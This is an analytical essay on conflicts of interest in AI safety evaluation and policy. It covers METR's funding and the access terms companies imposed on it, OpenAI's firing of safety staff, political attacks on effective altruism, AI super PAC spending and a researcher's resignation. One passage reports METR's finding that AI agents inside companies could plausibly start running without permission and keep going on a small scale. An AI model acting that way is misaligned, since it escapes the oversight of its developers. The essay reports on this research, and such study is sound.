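METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, so it can't receive the gifts of Anthropic shares that other safety groups hope for. It has many donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people who work at the trading firm Jane Street. It also gets government money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

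METR shares only some of its donors with effective altruism, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It does not name Coefficient Giving as a donor, although its list ends with "many others". The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, another donor, are backed by two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt respectively. METR's ban therefore covers people who work for AI companies but not people who have invested in them. METR has many other donors, so it is unlikely to depend much on either man.

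Refusing company money makes it harder for METR to hire. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it must compete with AI companies for staff because it has to judge technical arguments made by the companies' own researchers. Barnes once worked at OpenAI, as did the economist Tom Cunningham. Ajeya Cotra came from Open Philanthropy and Ryan Greenblatt from its grantee Redwood Research. A former employee might be too kind to old colleagues or might have left because of a quarrel with them, so a CV alone doesn't show which way any bias runs. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report.

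Apollo Research, another evaluator, instead asks companies to pay a fair market price for its work, arguing that evaluators should operate like an established profession. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Charging the company under review has a precedent in accounting, where firms charge the companies they audit. However, the law requires many companies to have an auditor, so a company that dismisses a strict one has to find another. No similar general law requires American AI companies to admit an evaluator.

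METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Companies normally charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and METR estimated that its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI provided for free. METR can't pay salaries with free tokens, so they give it less incentive to favor OpenAI than a fee would. They still save METR money that it would otherwise have to raise.

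### What METR gives up for access

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how much control a company keeps when it lets evaluators in voluntarily. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026, then published a 91-page report. OpenAI had planned on two days and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. In a September letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data from only one week of the incident. The researchers could not query the main model in the incident, which OpenAI had also blocked its own staff from using.

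Press reports called this work an independent audit. METR has generally claimed less. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

METR has also been frank about the drawbacks of good relations with AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models, including the models' private reasoning. METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission and keep going. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make the operation very hard to stop.

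The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. They did have other powers:

- Any company could leave the project without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential details. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material very important to its conclusions.
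- Each company saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information.

METR wrote that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" had influenced these terms and some of its smaller decisions, including how hard it resisted removals. It also avoided comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.

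A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The same reader said METR had dropped unflattering claims to protect its relationships. This is harsher than METR's own account, in which the dropped claims were both shaky and marginal. Any careful researcher would drop such claims. The more serious problem is that METR's readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left after a bad result.

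Secrecy also limits what METR's staff can say afterwards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would not share such models without rules like these, but the rules may prevent someone who learns something alarming from warning anyone outside the project.

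### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

An evaluator also relies on company staff to explain what it is examining. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

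The three gave their own accounts in a four-page letter and separate posts on 8 October:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of getting into an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
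- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a company. He had been working with other AI companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September.

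Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private, and "talking to METR" could mean anything from answering its questions to handing over files that OpenAI had decided to withhold. But walking METR's main contact out of the building without a written explanation would also be an effective way to discourage frank conversations with evaluators. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR, which is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI dismissed all three for helping METR. Neither side mentioned effective altruism.

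The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to place assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, settling disputes and publishing results.

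The fear about restrictions was more accurate. Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. Many safety researchers thought the new programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but thought that OpenAI had chosen credible groups and deserved some credit for doing this voluntarily. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused the shortfall, and OpenAI had been tightly limiting METR's access before they happened.

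### Outlook, payment and access compared

A shared outlook can narrow the range of dangers that evaluators look for, as it can in government institutes. It seems less likely to make them lenient, because someone who fears advanced AI is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to hide it, although friendships with people at the company could make them more lenient. Evaluators with different outlooks can correct for these biases by checking one another's work, if AI companies give them all access.

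Payment is a more direct threat, but evaluators can limit it. Apollo bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to favour a client, though a firm that wants repeat business still has a reason to please its client. The worst damage in Epoch's case came from the contract terms, which gave OpenAI the answers and a veto over being named. Epoch could have taken the same fee under a contract without that veto, and Besiroglu conceded that it should have pushed harder for one.

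AI companies' power to withdraw access is currently the most important source of pressure on evaluators. METR refuses the companies' money, but it reports that needing their cooperation still affected how it designed an assessment and what it contested. There is no comparable first-hand account of the effect of a shared outlook. An evaluator that loses a donor can also look for another, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. METR would still depend on this access if none of its staff had ties to effective altruism.

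Respected evaluators have some leverage because the companies want the credibility they bring. OpenAI signed with METR again less than three months after a report that had embarrassed the company. But a company that finds one evaluator too strict can invite a more lenient one without explaining why.

A law that guaranteed access for qualified evaluators would remove most of this pressure and make Apollo's model of paid evaluation safer. Even without such a law, evaluators can refuse some of the terms. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. If it names every participating company on the first day, any withdrawal will be public.

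## Effective altruism ties as a political accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of scaring people into supporting regulation that would benefit the company. Over the next year, opponents of AI regulation increasingly accused companies, charities and a researcher who had just quit his job of having ties to effective altruism, as if the ties alone were wrongdoing. Some of these accusations touched on real conflicts of interest, though often not the ones the accusers had in mind. Several of the accusers also had a lot of money at stake.

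### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The dispute began with an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. 404 Media reported that Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns. Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

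Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. A large company can do this by backing rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors can't.

Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should make the most of AI's benefits, such as medical breakthroughs. He also described Anthropic's work with the government and repeated its support for a national standard, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). This showed that Anthropic was not the administration's enemy, but left open whether the company stood to gain from regulation.

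The content of the rules is a better defence. SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed that September, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it an unlikely way to crush start-ups. Anthropic could still benefit in other ways, for example if strict rules led cautious customers to prefer a company known for safety.

Sacks had identified a real financial interest, but it comes from selling AI and would exist even if nobody at Anthropic had heard of effective altruism. His claim that the fear was a strategy is weaker, because the founders were worried about AI years before they had a company to protect. Anthropic may well be motivated by both profit and conviction. The economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of situation "bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for profit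 and Baptists supported them out of conviction.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, also had financial interests in AI. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, would normally have kept him out of decisions affecting those companies, but the White House gave him two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The law allows a waiver when the appointing official decides that an interest is too small to affect the person's work. Sacks had agreed to sell many of his holdings, but his filings did not show the dates of his sales or the value of what he kept. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict.

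A waiver makes it legal for an official to work on a matter, but the official still has the interest. Sacks invests in start-ups, and he was shaping national AI policy while accusing a company of harming them. By Thompson's definition that is a conflict of interest, and a more direct one than most of the ties critics have found among effective altruists.

He has since left the post but still advises President Trump. In August 2026 he repeated the regulatory capture charge on "All In", the podcast he co-hosts, as Fortune (2026) reported.

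### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also suspected that Elon Musk had funded its critics or had a hand in their criticism. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). As part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI asked the groups for all their communications about him and full information on their donors (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*).

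OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. Johnston learned of the subpoena in August (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about the bill, and that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it (reproduced in thezvi, *OpenAI #15*).

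Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, replied that Encode had joined the legal fight by siding with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to uncover possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors (The Decoder). Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

The question about Musk was fair. He owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so if he had secretly paid for a campaign against it, legislators and the court would have wanted to know. The demand for Calvin's messages about a state bill is much harder to justify, because they would reveal little about who funded Encode but a lot about its plans and conversations with lawmakers. Such demands may also deter a group with one employee from criticising a company with expensive lawyers.

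Nobody appears to have published evidence that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project, even after his lawsuit went to trial.

Encode has a supporter linked to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) reports that Encode's website names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn finances, among its backers. Anthropic and Encode also both supported SB 53. None of this shows that Tallinn or Anthropic told Encode what to say, but this publicly available link to a competitor is closer than any known to have come out of the subpoenas.

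### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come mainly from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
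|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| What is hard to trace | More than $30 million routed through new Delaware companies | Money that reaches its super PACs through a nonprofit |

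The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went on the race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Stan's figures for the race add up to slightly more. Bores, whom the industry spent money to defeat, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

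AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker run by Molly White, who writes a reader-funded newsletter. Leading the Future avoided most close races in the general election, but it spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Both networks disclosed their biggest backers but left gaps in their disclosures. Leading the Future's donors appear in federal filings, but the final recipients of its money are harder to trace when it passes through newly created companies. A watchdog alleges that this practice breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

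Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, and barred it from spending the money on elections. But Wang reports that one of the network's super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, gets most of its money from that nonprofit, which gets most of its money from Anthropic. Perhaps the restriction did not cover every gift, or the nonprofit used other donors' money for elections and Anthropic's for everything else. In the second case, the restriction would have made little difference, because each restricted dollar would have freed a dollar from another donor for campaigning.

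Wang took the figure for the super PAC's funding from Transformer, a news site on AI policy published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell has funding linked to effective altruism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The tie hardly matters here, because the figure is unflattering to Anthropic and readers can check it against federal filings.

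Both sides have ordinary commercial interests. Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman could lose money if Congress passes strict rules, and Anthropic could gain or lose depending on what the rules require. Calling one network "EA-linked" and the other "pro-innovation" hides this similarity. Descriptions of the industry side can also be imprecise. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) called Leading the Future's side "backed by OpenAI", but the known money came from OpenAI's president and investors. Wang made a similar mistake in writing that two congressmen had accepted donations from Anthropic. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, and the database he cites counts donations from a company's employees and political action committee as the company's.

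### The administration's campaign against the movement

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was a hoax. Sacks described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

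A week later a memo was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and used the heading "The Anthropic knot" for the ties between the Amodei siblings and the movement. At least one of these ties, Daniela Amodei's marriage to the former head of Open Philanthropy, is real and matters for conflicts of interest. But the adviser buried it among complaints about veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of those complaints to Dario Amodei.

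Curi and Caputo also quoted a Democratic donor who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and their claims about AI safety "bullshit". The donor had invested in an AI company. Because the donor is anonymous, readers know this only from the reporters and can't find out which company it was.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into law. If that was the aim, it was not working, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans, far more than could be effective altruists, thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

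Some of the movement's replies also missed the point. Singer (2026) pointed out in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it isn't evidence about AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that critics sometimes misread the movement because its ideas are "just strange enough". The article, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), covered the movement's links to Anthropic in some detail but did not mention that Robinson had been an Anthropic trustee until January.

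The accusations also conflict. Sacks thinks the movement is trying to hold the AI industry back, while Williams thinks it is too close to the industry to do so. Both can find examples because effective altruists disagree about AI companies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that neither company was developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

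Coxon left Anthropic after about four months. Employees' shares start to vest after six, so he would have received his first shares at around the time of the company's listing. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up the shares removed one financial interest and cost him money, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. He had also worked at OpenAI, so anyone checking his interests would want to know whether he holds shares there.

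A week later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the public had the story wrong. He portrayed Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who had joined the companies and then chosen when to leave, as part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears were sincere and his technical skills real.

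| Goertzel's evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly had EA grants | He was interested in politics before he worked on large AI models |
| He received $20,159 in 2022 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme, according to the Capital Research Center | A direct financial tie to the movement's largest donors |
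| 80,000 Hours has advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within | Other people have had the same plan |
| Coxon told Time he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI | He intended to go into advocacy |

The scholarship is the most important item. If the Capital Research Center read the foundation's filings correctly, Coxon received money from the movement before he worked at an AI company, and readers who thought he was a programmer with no earlier views on AI risk were mistaken. But Goertzel himself called the exact figure "online gossip" because he could no longer find public records of the recipients.

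None of this is evidence that anyone organised the resignation. To show that, Goertzel would need something like a draft of the post edited by other people, a publicist's invoice, or journalists who had been briefed in advance. His argument from timing is also weak. Coxon gained credibility by leaving before his shares vested, but he might have left then either as a calculated move or because he could no longer stand the job.

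Writing in the Stanford Review, Wang alleged more broadly that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to exploit Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development. The letter was coordinated, as any letter with 1,300 signatures has to be, and it named the two nonprofits that had helped, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards.

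Wang's evidence about Guidelight's leaders varies in quality. Page Hedley's ties to effective altruism are well documented: he has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences and was a director at Longview Philanthropy. Wang's case against Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is that he once worked for an institute founded by a "fellow effective altruist", a label for which Wang offers no evidence, and that he donated to a super PAC that Anthropic's money also reached. Adler harshly criticised Anthropic to Nolan a month later, which would be odd if he were its ally.

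Goertzel and Wang have connections of their own, as does Sacks, who used to edit the Stanford Review. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, which is trying to build human-level AI, so the slowdown Coxon wants could stop his life's work. He was once director of research at the Singularity Institute, one of the groups from which the AI safety movement grew. That job clearly didn't determine Goertzel's opinions, and it would be wrong to assume that Coxon's scholarship determined his.

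### What a tie can show about a claim

Even if Goertzel was right and effective altruists planned the resignation in detail, AI would be no more or less dangerous. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

But the source does matter when people have to take someone's word for something, as they often do. Coxon's post made a claim about what people inside the companies believe, which most readers can't observe, so they have to decide how far to trust him. It also claimed that AI could kill everyone. Readers can assess that without relying on his word, by examining the arguments and test results themselves or asking someone who disagrees with him to do it.

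A simple calculation shows how much a tie should count. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a researcher then warns that it is.

| How often the researcher warns if the model is dangerous | How often if it is safe | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

The researcher in the first row is careful, so the warning should worry the legislator a lot. The one in the second row tends to see danger everywhere, so the same warning should worry the legislator much less. The researcher in the last row would give the warning whatever the facts were, so the legislator learns nothing from it and the chance of danger stays at 20%. It doesn't fall below 20%, because the researcher's bias doesn't make the model safer. The same arithmetic applies to an investor who would call every model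 safe.

A tie is a reason to ask which row someone belongs in. One way to find out is to see whether other people confirm what the person said, ideally people with opposing interests. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's own alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems, according to an automated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its staff had a financial reason to say the opposite. The alignment lead's statement supports Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, since insiders may share the same mistaken assumptions.

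### Why voters and lawmakers should still know

The best argument for making these ties public is that legislators can't rerun safety tests themselves, so they look for agreement among people who seem independent. In one week, a senator might read a memo from a fellow in her office, a think tank's report, an evaluator's findings and a newspaper interview with someone who has quit an AI company, and conclude that four people have separately reached the same view. If one foundation has funded all four at some point in their careers, she has less independent evidence than she thinks. All four could still be right, but knowing about the funding would give her a reason to seek a fifth opinion from someone with a different background.

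Journalism can be part of the same problem. The Washington Examiner reported that Tarbell's fellowship grew from seven journalists in 2024 to sixteen in 2025, and that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that has since published pieces critical of AI companies. The grant's stated purpose was to fund journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth, so the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy bought coverage of AI. Readers who see the same worry in a report and a news story would still want to know whether the two share a funder.

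Voters also have reason to care because AI laws will have large financial effects. Some people asking for stricter rules own part of Anthropic or hope for donations from people who do, and some asking for lighter rules own part of its competitors. People are entitled to know who might profit before deciding whom to believe.

Opponents will use whatever is disclosed as a smear, as the White House memo did with the Amodeis' family ties, but secrecy doesn't prevent this. Goertzel's article got much of its force from the impression that someone had left out Coxon's past, and Coxon could have dealt with that in one sentence about the scholarship. Such a sentence gives readers a fact they can weigh about who paid whom, which they don't get from "effective altruist" used as an insult.
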